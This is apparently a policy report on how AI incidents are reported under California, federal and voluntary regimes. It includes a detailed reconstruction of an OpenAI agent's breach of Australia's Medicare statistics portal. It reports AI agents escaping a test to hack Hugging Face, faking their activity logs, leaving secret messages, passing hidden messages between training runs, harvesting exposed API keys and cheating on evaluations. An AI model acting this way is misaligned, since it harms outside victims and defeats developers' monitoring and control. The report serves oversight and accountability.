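**Deception to subvert controls.** They considered this arguable. The agents had bypassed OpenAI's restrictions and tried to complete its test with stolen answers. But they might have just been using every available means to solve the task, and public information did not yet show whether they had tried to hide what they did. The evidence for deception has since become stronger. The news site Mission Local reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that agents had left secret messages for each other and faked parts of their own activity logs. Faking logs seems a fairly clear case of deceiving a developer to subvert its monitoring.

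**Outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour.** The agents were taking part in an evaluation of their hacking ability, so OpenAI could say that it had set out to elicit hacking. Arnold and Llerena think this condition was arguably met anyway, because the test was not meant to involve an attack on a real company. The wording supports their view, because the behaviour it refers to is deceiving the developer, which the test was not designed to elicit.

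Arnold and Llerena consider **materially increased catastrophic risk** the hardest condition to satisfy. Autonomous hacking can make an agent's actions more consequential, but so can most improvements in AI. The breach caused limited financial harm and no injuries, far short of a disaster with more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The best counterargument is that the law's definition of catastrophic risk specifically includes unsupervised cyberattacks and models that evade their developer's control, and the breach involved both. Even so, someone would have to show that the breach revealed a materially greater risk of harm on that scale, and the law provides no baseline for measuring the increase.

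All these conditions must be met, so doubt about the last is enough to make the duty uncertain. At a state hearing on 10 August, however, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, testified that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local. He testified before METR published its investigation, with the evidence about faked logs, on 26 August. That evidence weakens one possible reason for his conclusion but does little to settle the question of catastrophic risk. At the end of November, Fischer and Presta wrote that no AI breakout had clearly met the threshold in the state laws.

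A duty to report might not have made OpenAI disclose its role sooner. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing, KQED reported. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face announced the attack. A 15-day limit starting from OpenAI's discovery would probably have expired after 21 July. A stronger law could have added a fuller account, but California's current reporting form requires little more than a date and a short description.

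The breach has increased pressure to change the law. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California in August to strengthen it (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026). Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, thinks Governor Gavin Newsom should not have vetoed SB 1047, Wiener's earlier and tougher bill (Pho, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, 2026). In September Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new AI safety plans that revive parts of the vetoed bill (CalMatters, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026).

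### What federal law already requires

*Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) explains that no federal law gives AI developers a general duty to disclose dangerous model behaviour. Older laws apply when an incident causes a familiar kind of damage. A publicly traded company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of determining that it is material to investors. Every state requires companies to notify people when a security breach exposes certain personal information, and some also require them to notify regulators. Federal laws add similar duties in industries such as healthcare and finance.

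These laws help people whose data has leaked more than people trying to trace a misbehaving agent. If an agent breaks into a retailer and copies customer records, the retailer may have to tell its customers. It might comply without knowing that an AI developer was responsible. The developer may be able to explain the breach but not be required to tell any investors or customers.

Merken and Scarcella write that a company that discovers alarming AI behaviour in testing may still have no clear duty to disclose it unless there is a data breach, an effect on investors, harm to consumers or some other industry-specific trigger. One bill in Congress would require companies to report behaviour such as attempts to evade human oversight. It had not become law when Merken and Scarcella wrote in September, and Fischer and Presta still found no clear federal duty at the end of November.

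### What the federal guidance asks for

On 16 October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published their voluntary guidance on control incidents. It is for organisations that train and test highly capable agents, especially models before release and models with reduced safeguards, according to *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (gHale, 2026). The Hugging Face breach happened in those circumstances, which are also where it is least certain that European law applies.

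The breach would easily fit the guidance's definition of a control incident, because OpenAI told its agents to hack inside a closed environment and they took significant uninstructed action by leaving it. The definition does not require proof of deception, an injury or an increased risk of catastrophe. It also covers more than hacking. NIST, NSA and CISA give the examples of agents that operate physical equipment, contact outsiders or carry out financial transactions without authorisation.

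The agencies define a control near miss as an event that did not become a control incident but posed a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming one. For example, it can be a near miss when a firewall stops an agent from leaving a test environment.

The last three of the guidance's ten practices ask developers to coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly. The guidance therefore asks developers to contact the victim, which neither the EU AI Act nor SB 53 requires. Hoefer writes that it also provides channels for sharing information about incidents and near misses with the three agencies. The guidance asks developers to preserve evidence, keep logs that are hard to tamper with and reconstruct what the agents did. It then asks them to analyse the root cause, write an after-action report and strengthen their controls before letting the agents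 resume work.

The agencies largely leave triage to each developer, advising companies to set their own criteria and severity scores for incidents and near misses. They list severity scoring as future work. Until a common scale exists, two companies could rate the same escape differently, and one might decide not to send an alert. In November, NIST still listed sharing incident information as future work too.

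The guidance is voluntary, but SB 53 could make such a document binding in California. Cal OES may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose standards for reporting critical safety incidents are at least substantially equivalent to the state's. A developer could then choose to follow the federal standards instead, and would violate state law if it failed to meet them.

### The White House's demand for immediate disclosure

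President Trump's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, has asked companies for more than the agencies have, but in less detail. In October it told them to report rogue behaviour by their products and remedy it immediately. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force was responding to Anthropic's disclosure that a test model had submitted visa applications. The task force's leaders warned that "delayed notification" would not be tolerated, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

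The task force has no statutory authority, according to *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026), but a developer might reasonably comply with its demand to report solely because of who its leaders are. Andrew Ferguson, for example, also chairs the Federal Trade Commission, which can pursue companies for misrepresenting the safety of their systems. Emil Michael, the Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering, has threatened to use export controls and other executive tools against AI companies that do not cooperate with the government, according to The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*.

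At its first official meeting, on 15 October, the task force assigned Michael to build a reporting process for AI companies. Stan writes that the process should give the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards) and other problems. It would cover more than the control incidents in the agencies' guidance, because people as well as AI agents can cause these problems. The task force did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting.

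The process does not appear to be operating yet. *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, on the software company Emergent's news page, reports that the task force met again on 12 November and that Michael discussed continuing work with companies on standard reporting protocols. The task force also urged agencies to limit the liability of companies that report, a softer approach than its October warning. EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026), which relays a Reuters report, adds that the task force discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks. Alerts would then come from victims as well as developers.

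On 3 December the task force and company leaders set deadlines for four goals of the White House accord, a nonbinding agreement that AI companies had signed in September. One goal was to hire external safety auditors by the end of the month, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), which cites Semafor. Auditors might find unreported incidents, but hiring them does not create an office to receive alerts. By early December the government seems not to have announced which office would receive alerts under Michael's process, what form they should take or how quickly anyone would read them. Developers can meanwhile report control incidents through the channels to NIST, the NSA and CISA, but it is less clear whom the White House expects them to call about a jailbreak or an ordinary hack.

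The Justice Department has not filled the gap. In guidance issued on the same day, it described how it expects companies to detect and fix AI problems quickly, but ruled out acting as a "general regulator" of the technology, according to *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026).

| Source of the duty or request | What triggers an alert | Who receives it | Time limit | Status |
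|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incident | Cal OES | 15 days from discovery | Legal duty |
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incident with imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | An "appropriate" authority that the developer chooses | 24 hours | Legal duty |
| New York, RAISE Act | Essentially the same definition | DIGIT, which monitors incidents | 72 hours | Legal duty from the start of 2027 |
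| Illinois, SB 315 | Essentially the same definition | A state agency | 72 hours | Legal duty from the start of 2027 |
| Federal securities rules | Cybersecurity incident material to investors | Investors, through a public filing | 4 business days from finding it material | Legal duty for listed companies |
| State data-breach laws | Exposure of certain personal information | People affected and, in some cases, regulators | Varies | Legal duty |
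| NIST, NSA and CISA guidance | Control incident or near miss | Affected parties, the three agencies and the public, as appropriate | No legal deadline | Voluntary |
| White House task force | Rogue behaviour, breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other issues | Not publicly settled | "Immediately" | Political demand |

### The case for narrow triggers, and against them

A narrow reporting duty has practical advantages. Preparing a report takes staff away from containing an incident, and the California Legislature wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. Agencies can also read only so many reports. Arnold and Llerena cite METR's finding that AI models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tests. If every such attempt required a report, Cal OES would have to review a great many trivial cases and could miss a serious one.

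Developers also have reason to worry that a report could reveal trade secrets or a weakness that others could exploit. Hoefer points out that a candid account of what failed, and when engineers knew, would be valuable to a plaintiff or prosecutor. California exempts the reports from public records requests, but the exemption does not stop the state from passing a report to another part of government.

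Arnold and Llerena think the present triggers are far too narrow, because the government will usually already know about an event that causes mass casualties or enormous losses. Under the fourth category, a developer may need an investigation to establish whether a model deceived it or poses a greater catastrophic risk, but the report is meant to prompt that investigation. GovAI adds that the public learned of the recent incidents only through independent research and disclosures by AI companies, their victims and government evaluators, even though several jurisdictions already had reporting rules.

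The objection that reporting is too burdensome is weak against California's present form, which a company could complete in a few paragraphs. Arnold and Llerena would allow a simple notice at first, with details after the developer has contained the incident, and would require more demanding disclosures only in narrowly defined cases. They accept slower deadlines for many events, including ones like the Hugging Face breach. The risk of overload is a more serious objection, especially for near misses, because there is no common severity scale yet to separate a blocked attempt from an escape that nearly caused damage. That risk is a good reason to sort or combine minor reports, but not to leave out a break-in at another company.

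Matias and Zhang object that laws covering only models trained with great computing power miss smaller ones that people run on their own machines. A wider list of incidents would not solve this problem. In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that publicly available local models could power a worm that adapts as it spreads from one device to the next. The company that released such a model might be unable to see the attack. Matias and Zhang would base the rules on an agent's autonomy, tools and setting, and require the companies that deploy it to report too.

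## What voluntary channels exist between companies, security teams and governments

Companies, security teams and governments can share alerts through voluntary channels when no law requires them to. Most of what outsiders know about these channels comes from the organisations that run them. A published procedure shows that a company has agreed on some steps and gives outsiders something to hold it to, but it can't show that anyone checks the inbox at weekends or that staff would follow the steps when the news is embarrassing.

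### How security researchers report a software flaw

The best-established channel is coordinated vulnerability disclosure, a procedure for telling a software maker about a flaw before telling the public. The aim is for customers to have a fix before attackers know enough to exploit the flaw. A typical case goes like this:

1. A finder, often an independent researcher, reports the flaw privately to the vendor and explains how to reproduce it.
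2. The vendor acknowledges the report, checks that the flaw is real and judges how severe it is.
3. If the vendor does not answer, or the flaw affects many companies' products, the finder can bring in a coordinator. A well-known one is the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which looks for the right contacts and passes messages between them.
4. The vendor writes and tests a fix.
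5. The parties publish the details on an agreed date, usually with a catalogue number that lets customers check whether their own software has the flaw.

CERT/CC cannot order a vendor to fix a flaw, but it can publish details of the flaw. Its policy is normally to publish 45 days after the first report, whether or not a fix exists, though it may change the date if attackers are already using the flaw. A vendor that ignores the report therefore knows its customers will hear about the problem anyway. Few other channels for AI alerts set a deadline for publication.

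### Where the procedure fits AI, and where it does not

AI products contain a lot of ordinary software, and the usual procedure works for it. In 2024 CERT/CC published a warning about Keras, a popular library for building AI models. Someone could hide code in a model file, and older versions of Keras would run it when a user loaded the file. Keras had maintainers, and users could protect themselves by installing a newer version.

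An AI model may have a flaw that no single vendor is responsible for and no patch can fully fix. In 2020 CERT/CC warned that image classifiers and similar systems trained by the standard method can mislabel inputs crafted by attackers. No single vendor was responsible for the method, and no update could remove the weakness everywhere. In 2025 CERT/CC warned about jailbreaks that worked on chatbots from several competing companies. Each company could tighten its chatbot's filters, but users might get around them by rewording the jailbreak.

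A vendor may be unable to reproduce a fault in an AI model because the model gives a different answer each time. Retraining the model may remove one bad behaviour and introduce another. If people run downloaded copies on their own machines, the developer can release a better version but cannot make anyone install it. Publishing a fault is also riskier when there is no complete fix, since the wording of a jailbreak is often all that an attacker needs.

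In the invented hospital case, the procedure would suit a drug assistant that follows instructions planted in a document. It is less clear what a coordinator would do about a model that mixes up two units of measurement. The coordinator could look for a contact at the developer, but might reasonably decide that a dosing error is not a security flaw.

A channel run by CISA has the same limit. Its *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*, published in January 2025, lists what companies should include when they voluntarily report an attack on an AI system or a weakness in one, and explains how CISA may pass the information to other agencies and companies at risk. The playbook covers threats to the confidentiality, integrity or availability of computer systems, which may not include an assistant recommending the wrong dose of a drug.

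Coordinated disclosure can also be too slow. It deals with flaws, which can wait several weeks if nobody is exploiting them yet. When an AI agent is already inside another company's servers, the victim needs to reach someone by phone right away.

Several researchers want to adapt the procedure to AI. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard form for reporting AI flaws, company programmes that accept reports of more than security bugs, and a shared system for sending one report to every developer whose model may have the same flaw. The shared system is meant for cases like the jailbreaks that worked on many chatbots. At present, a finder may have to write to each company separately and hope that each one recognises the problem.

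Finders also have legal worries. Testing a model's safeguards can break its terms of service, so a researcher who reports a flaw may be admitting to a breach of contract. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommended safe harbours, which would protect outside evaluators who test in good faith from such consequences. This would probably bring in more alerts from researchers, but it would do little for an accidental finder such as the pharmacist, who has broken no rules and mainly needs to know where to send a report.

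### The agreement among leading developers

Developers also have a channel for warning each other. In March 2025 the member companies of the Frontier Model Forum signed a voluntary agreement to share information about the risks of advanced AI. According to FMF, sharing began as a pilot among Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Anything they share must fall into one of three categories:

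- **Vulnerabilities, weaknesses and exploitable flaws**, such as jailbreaks or tampering with training data.
- **Threats**, meaning attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it, including clues about who is responsible.
- **Capabilities of concern**, meaning abilities that could lead to large-scale harm, such as helping to make biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or acting autonomously.

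Companies that receive information may use it only for safety and security purposes, such as improving safeguards, detecting attacks and preparing for incidents. FMF built legal and technical arrangements to protect trade secrets and comply with competition law.

The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) information-sharing agreement has no separate category for incidents, but a developer whose agents had escaped from a test could still share how they did it, because the agreement covers autonomy and hacking as capabilities of concern. That information would not reach a victim outside the six companies in the pilot, which do not include Hugging Face, any hospital or any computer emergency response team (CERT). FMF says it wants to include other developers and is exploring how to share information with governments.

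The model that confuses units is a borderline case. FMF's first category includes weaknesses that compromise a model's "intended functionality", which a dosing error surely does. But FMF describes the scope as deliberately narrow and aimed at the most serious and distinctive risks of advanced AI, so a developer could easily conclude that a mistake about milligrams falls outside it.

FMF calls the first year's results promising and says shared information has led to concrete improvements at member companies. It doesn't say how many warnings the companies exchanged or how quickly anyone acted on them, and it describes no individual case. Without such figures, outsiders can't tell how much members use the exchange. FMF could publish a count of warnings and a typical response time without revealing the details of a jailbreak, which there are good reasons to keep secret.

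### Whether near misses belong in voluntary channels

The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes information sharing from incident reporting and incident response, and on that basis argues that near misses and weaker warning signs generally belong in voluntary sharing. It is concerned that a broad legal duty to report would overwhelm authorities with minor reports and make companies less candid with each other. It also warns against letting participation in voluntary sharing trigger a legal duty to report.

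A tip from a competitor could make a developer aware of its model's part in a serious incident, and so start the time limit for reporting it under the EU's code of practice. A company that feared this time limit might prefer not to receive the tip.

FMF is not a neutral party, because its members would have to write the reports that it wants to limit. Its argument is reasonable for an escape attempt that a firewall blocked, since other developers are the people most likely to learn from it. The argument is weaker for an event that nearly harmed an outsider. If an agent had reached a hospital's login page, the hospital would want to know, but it would not find out through the voluntary channel.

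Sidhu and colleagues point out that mature high-risk industries routinely collect reports of near misses to find hazards, but they found no widely adopted equivalent for AI. They also found no standard way to classify AI incidents, which makes it hard to compare how different companies triage them. Two members of the Frontier Model Forum could see the same behaviour in their models, and only one might think it worth mentioning.

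OpenAI was working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety problems by mid-September, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). Digi.no's *OpenAI samarbeider med Anthropic og Google om KI-sikkerhet*, citing Bloomberg, reports that the companies had been in contact for several weeks and that OpenAI's Chris Lehane saw no need for an exemption from competition law. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three companies plan a standards body without government oversight and hope to launch it by early 2027. Such a body could agree on the missing severity scale even if it never handled alerts.

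### What companies have disclosed about their own procedures

In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, compared eight developers' published policies and surveyed companies about their practices. The topics included whether a company had a framework for reporting serious incidents and whether it had promised to notify a government about certain dangers.

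| Company | Framework for reporting serious incidents | Commitment to notify a government |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | None found | Will notify a relevant US government body if a model needs stronger protections than the company's ASL-2 safety standard |
| Google DeepMind | None found | "Aims" to share information if a model reaches a critical capability level and poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety |
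| OpenAI, Meta and xAI | None found | None found |
| DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud | Chinese rules require reports about unlawful AI-generated content and misuse by users | The same rules require them to report to the authorities |

The commitments from Anthropic and Google DeepMind depend on what a model can do. They could give a government early warning of a dangerous capability, but a model that everyone considers fairly weak could cause an incident without triggering either commitment. The Chinese rules apply to events, but mainly those involving unlawful content. The Future of Life Institute notes that the rules are not directly tied to catastrophic risks.

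"None found" refers only to public documents, and some of these companies may have had internal procedures. The comparison also predates California's SB 53, which required large developers to publish their response procedures, so it is better read as a record of what companies chose to disclose.

The Future of Life Institute quotes survey answers from OpenAI and Z.ai on incident response. OpenAI described formal response plans, escalation thresholds and on-call staff. It also said it could withdraw a model update worldwide, and had done so after an update made GPT-4o too flattering. Z.ai listed seven measures, including a live emergency drill in the past year, a round-the-clock duty roster and a tested ability to restore an earlier model within 12 hours. It also said that, for specific risks such as biology or hacking, it had contacts at government agencies and a protocol for reaching them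 within 24 hours.

Outsiders can partly check the claim about GPT-4o, because users saw the model change. They can't check Z.ai's government contacts without hearing from the agencies. OpenAI's plans didn't prevent the delay in tracing the Hugging Face breach to its own test. The delay doesn't show that the survey answer was false, because on-call staff can only escalate a problem that someone has detected.

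### OpenAI's disclosure framework

OpenAI has since published its own procedure. In early September 2026, after reports about its agents' messages on the German wiki, the company wrote that it was "past time" to define standards for sharing misalignment incidents, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard for Revealing AI Alignment*. (A model is misaligned when it pursues goals or uses methods its developer did not intend.) OpenAI promised a framework within weeks.

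The wiki incident, in which AI agents made roughly 18,000 posts on an abandoned website, showed why existing rules were not enough. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* that the EU code sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm. The posts don't fit either description well. Constantin also relays a Reuters report that OpenAI's leaders had known about the wiki for weeks without saying so publicly.

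OpenAI kept its promise. On 16 September it published OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, together with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour. Any employee may flag a suspected case, as Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, describe. Safety and alignment staff then review it and choose one of three tracks:

- If a case is ready for disclosure, OpenAI will report it publicly within six business days.
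- If it needs a minor investigation, OpenAI will report it within 12 business days.
- If it needs a larger investigation, disclosure will take longer. OpenAI expects this track to apply mostly to complex cases involving third parties.

OpenAI may publish a first notice before it finishes investigating. It may also hold back details for security or legal reasons, or to give others time to fix a flaw. If colleagues overrule an employee who thinks OpenAI should disclose an incident, the employee can take the matter to senior leadership.

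The deadlines could considerably shorten how long reports are held in cases without an outside victim. One of the six reports concerned models that had used an internal software repository to pass messages between training runs that were supposed to be separate. Nobody outside the company needed an urgent warning, but other developers could check their own systems for the same behavior.

The framework is less reassuring for cases that involve outsiders, which OpenAI expects to disclose most slowly. The delay may be justified, since a victim might need time to fix a vulnerability before the public hears of it. But a deadline for publication is different from a deadline for telling the victim. In another of the six cases, a model searched public code on GitHub for API keys (passwords that let one program use another) that people had exposed by accident. The owner of such a key needs a direct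 message to know to cancel it, and a blog post that leaves out the owner's name is not much help.

The framework also does not address delays in detection. OpenAI says the six reports cover behaviour it had observed in the previous six months, but Fried and Sabin date the earliest incident to October 2025. If both are right, OpenAI took at least four months to notice that incident, and six business days would be a small part of the total delay.

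The framework commits only OpenAI. Kai Chen, a research lead on the company's alignment team, told Fried and Sabin that OpenAI was acting voluntarily because the industry had no shared framework with explicit disclosure standards. OpenAI decides whether a case counts as misalignment, which track it belongs on and whether a legal concern justifies delay. Outsiders could test its performance if every report included the dates when the event happened, an employee flagged it and OpenAI first contacted anyone affected.

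### What AI safety institutes receive

Companies mainly give AI safety institutes access to their models. In August 2024 the US institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that let it test major new models before and after release. The UK's AI Security Institute also tests models by voluntary arrangement. In December 2025 it published research on more than 30 advanced systems, according to the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026).

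This access lets the institutes raise alerts themselves. In 2025 CAISI found security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer on the user's behalf, and reported them to the company. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. This was ordinary coordinated disclosure in which a government body found the flaws. It presumably went quickly because the two organisations were already in contact and OpenAI was clearly responsible for the fix.

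There is much less public evidence of companies alerting institutes. CAISI's 2024 announcement covered testing and research. It did not describe a duty for either company to report incidents, or specify which warnings the institute would have to forward to a regulator, a CERT or the police. American developers have had a clearer place to send reports since October 2026, when NIST (which houses CAISI), the NSA and CISA published voluntary guidance on control incidents.

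The institutes can share at least some findings with each other. The American and British institutes jointly tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI in late 2024 and published results. Institutes from several countries have also run joint tests through an international network. These tests were planned, and the companies had agreed to them. An unexpected alert about one company's model would be harder to share, because the institute depends on that company's goodwill for access to its next model.

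### How 24 countries compare

The World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, looked for signs that governments are ready to receive AI incident reports. Its researchers assessed 24 countries, including the United States, the United Kingdom, China, India and Japan, using public information up to 31 August 2026. They applied six criteria:

1. The country has an official channel for reporting AI incidents.
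2. A law or formal rule requires certain incidents to be reported.
3. The reporting arrangements explicitly cover near misses or other warning signs.
4. Formal arrangements exist for institutions to pass incident information to each other or to the public.
5. Officials have published records since 2024 of receiving, handling or reporting on specific incidents.
6. Officials have responded to incidents in the country that appear in public databases.

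The researchers used the answers to place each country in one of five tiers. Only around a quarter of the countries, or about six, reached the top two, compared with about two-thirds for monitoring AI risks and around 40% for emergency response. Fewer than 30% reached them for sharing risk information and running exercises across borders. Governments seem to have found it easier to watch for AI risks in general than to receive and pass on news of a particular incident.

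Only the top tier requires a country to have an arrangement for passing alerts to another institution. A country can reach the second-highest tier by meeting the first, second and fifth criteria, which means that it has a channel, a legal duty and a public record of handling an incident.

Individual countries are harder to judge. The researchers count EU law for France, Germany and Italy, so the AI Act's reporting duty for the most capable models should satisfy the second criterion in all three. They may also count state laws, so California's SB 53 could satisfy that criterion for the United States. The World Internet Conference does not combine its results into national scores and warns against reading them as a ranking.

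Secrecy can lower a country's result because the researchers recorded a "no" when they found no public evidence of an arrangement, though they acknowledge that one might exist. A government that receives alerts in confidence and acts on them quickly could look the same as one that receives none.

The researchers also excluded general cybersecurity rules that don't mention AI. This makes sense for measuring AI policy, but it leaves out some of the quickest channels, such as the 24-hour warning that NIS2 requires in Europe. Even in a country with a low result, a hospital might get fast help from a national CERT if an attacker planted false instructions in its documents, but the CERT might not know whom to call if the model had confused two units.

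## How OpenAI's alert about the Medicare portal travelled through the Australian government

In June 2026 one of OpenAI's agents broke into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government found out in September from an email to a public inbox. On 23 November the minister for government services, Katy Gallagher, tabled nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament at the request of Senator Fatima Payman, so outsiders can follow the alert almost step by step. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), an article in the Australian Computer Society's magazine, Information Age, reconstructs the sequence from these documents and gives times in Australian Eastern Standard Time.

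### What the agent accessed

The agent ran on an experimental model that OpenAI used only internally, without the full safeguards of its public products. OpenAI had asked it to research how much the government spends per person on skin medicines in Victorian communities. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare (AIHW), a federal statistics agency. It then used a weakness in the Medicare statistics portal, which the agency Services Australia runs, to reach the server behind the public pages.

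It ran commands there, wrote files, and retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics, according to a company statement quoted in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026). OpenAI found no access to individual patients' or clients' records. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the information "not particularly sensitive" and said it had since become public.

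OpenAI's models had also been active on three other government sites in June. They retrieved system settings and logs from the New South Wales crime statistics bureau, and used an exposed access key to retrieve survey totals from the Victorian health department. The material they downloaded from the AIHW appears to have been public already. By early October, OpenAI had notified Australia of a sixth affected site, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026).

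### Twelve weeks before Australia knew

The agent got into the Medicare portal between about 4 and 5 a.m. on Friday 19 June, Canberra time. It was still 18 June in the United States, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese and many news reports use that date. ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) gives the date as 18 July, which seems to be a mistake.

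Nobody in the Australian government noticed the intrusion. OpenAI found it only after the Hugging Face breach in July prompted it to review earlier training and evaluation runs, of which there were billions. Its security team had recorded the Medicare breach internally by 12 August.

OpenAI then waited four weeks before emailing an address that Services Australia keeps for cybersecurity tips from the public. It sent the email at 2.42 a.m. Canberra time on Thursday 10 September, which was Wednesday morning in California. In five paragraphs, OpenAI's security team reported a "security vulnerability", explained that an OpenAI model had used it to read files on the server, and offered a briefing and supporting evidence.

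OpenAI also alerted the Victorian health department on 10 September, but it did not alert the crime statistics bureau until 18 September or the AIHW until 24 September, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed*. OpenAI's review had identified the activity at all four agencies in mid-August, about six weeks before it alerted the AIHW.

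### From the inbox to the prime minister's office

Services Australia's cybersecurity team found the email during a "daily sweep" of the inbox at 2.12 p.m. on Friday 11 September, 35 and a half hours after it arrived. A daily check should normally find a message within about 24 hours, so Thursday's check apparently missed this one or did not happen.

The team began triage on Friday afternoon but did not start validating the report until Monday 14 September. That day Services Australia's chief information security officer, Garrett McDonald, gave other technology executives "an initial heads-up" about "a potential vulnerability". Staff were already working on repairs, and the agency's round-the-clock security operations centre continued the investigation overnight. On Tuesday the team confirmed the flaw was real. Services Australia notified the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the intelligence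 agency that also leads the government's cyber defence, that day, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), which relays the Guardian's reporting.

The news took longer to get beyond the technical agencies. The prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator, the National Office of Cyber Security and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard around 19 September, nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

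Services Australia first asked OpenAI for details on Tuesday 22 September, 12 days after the company had offered a briefing, and officials held a technical briefing with OpenAI that day. Gallagher said that until then the government had not been confident that it knew what the agent had been doing. Services Australia contacted OpenAI only after the alert had reached the coordinator and the prime minister's office, which suggests that wider escalation prompted the contact, though the order of events doesn't prove it.

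Some government staff worried in their messages that OpenAI would announce the breach before the government was ready. Albanese announced it himself in New York, after speaking to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) went online at 7.14 a.m. on 24 September in Canberra, which was the afternoon of 23 September in New York.

### Where the time went

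| Interval | From | To | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection delay | Breach, 19 June | OpenAI's internal record, by 12 August | About 54 days |
| Holding time | OpenAI's internal record | Email, 10 September | About 29 days |
| Pickup time | Email, 10 September, 2.42 a.m. | Daily sweep, 11 September, 2.12 p.m. | 35.5 hours |
| Transfer time to ASD | Daily sweep | Notice from Services Australia, 15 September | About 4 days |
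| Transfer time to the cyber coordinator, the AI Safety Institute and the prime minister's office | Daily sweep | About 19 September | About 8 days |

The first two lengths could each be off by a day because of time zones. OpenAI had recorded the breach "by" 12 August, so it may have noticed it a little earlier, which would shorten the detection delay and lengthen the holding time by the same amount. The widely quoted figure of 84 days between breach and email is based on an American date for the breach and an Australian date for the email, and it falls to 83 when both are in the same time zone.

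How long an alert takes to reach someone who can act on it depends on the action needed. The people who opened OpenAI's email could repair the portal themselves, so the alert did not need to be passed on for that purpose, although a weekend went by before validation began. They could not check whether the agent had visited other departments or question OpenAI on behalf of the whole government. The bodies better placed to do that heard four to eight days later.

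The coordinator learned of the breach about 92 days after it happened. OpenAI took 54 of those days to notice the breach and another 29 to report it. If Services Australia had watched the inbox around the clock and forwarded the email to everyone within the hour, the coordinator would have known about nine days sooner. If OpenAI had sent the same email on 12 August, the coordinator would have known 29 days sooner. If alerts to Australia had been subject to a five-day limit like the one in the EU's code of practice for cybersecurity breaches, the gain would have been about 24 days. Only better monitoring of OpenAI's agents, or of the portal, could have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI noticed.

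Delays at the inbox can still matter. This agent had finished its work long before anyone wrote an email, and OpenAI found no evidence that it had kept any lasting access, so the delay mainly left the portal's weakness open to anyone else who found it. But if OpenAI had caught an agent while it was still inside the server and had written to the same address at once, the 35 hours in the inbox and the weekend that followed would have been nearly the whole delay, and the agent could have done a lot in that time.

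The email's wording may also have slowed the alert. OpenAI reported a vulnerability to an address for vulnerabilities, and the recipients checked that the flaw existed and fixed it, as such teams usually do. But the email also described an incident, because an AI model had already broken in without being instructed to. Staff could confirm the flaw without asking OpenAI anything about the model, and they asked nothing for 12 days.

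A single case can't establish how long such alerts usually take, and this one is unusual because few incidents cause a political row that ends with officials' text messages in parliament. It does show that a developer's willingness to send an alert doesn't guarantee that the right people will get it promptly. OpenAI volunteered the information and offered help, and the receiving agency had a security team on duty day and night, but the coordinator didn't hear until nine days later. The evidence is weaker for what happened inside OpenAI. Officials' messages document events after 10 September, but the date OpenAI noticed the breach comes only from the company, so its account is also the only basis for working out how long it took to detect the breach and how long it then waited to report it.

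### OpenAI's explanation and the complaints on both sides

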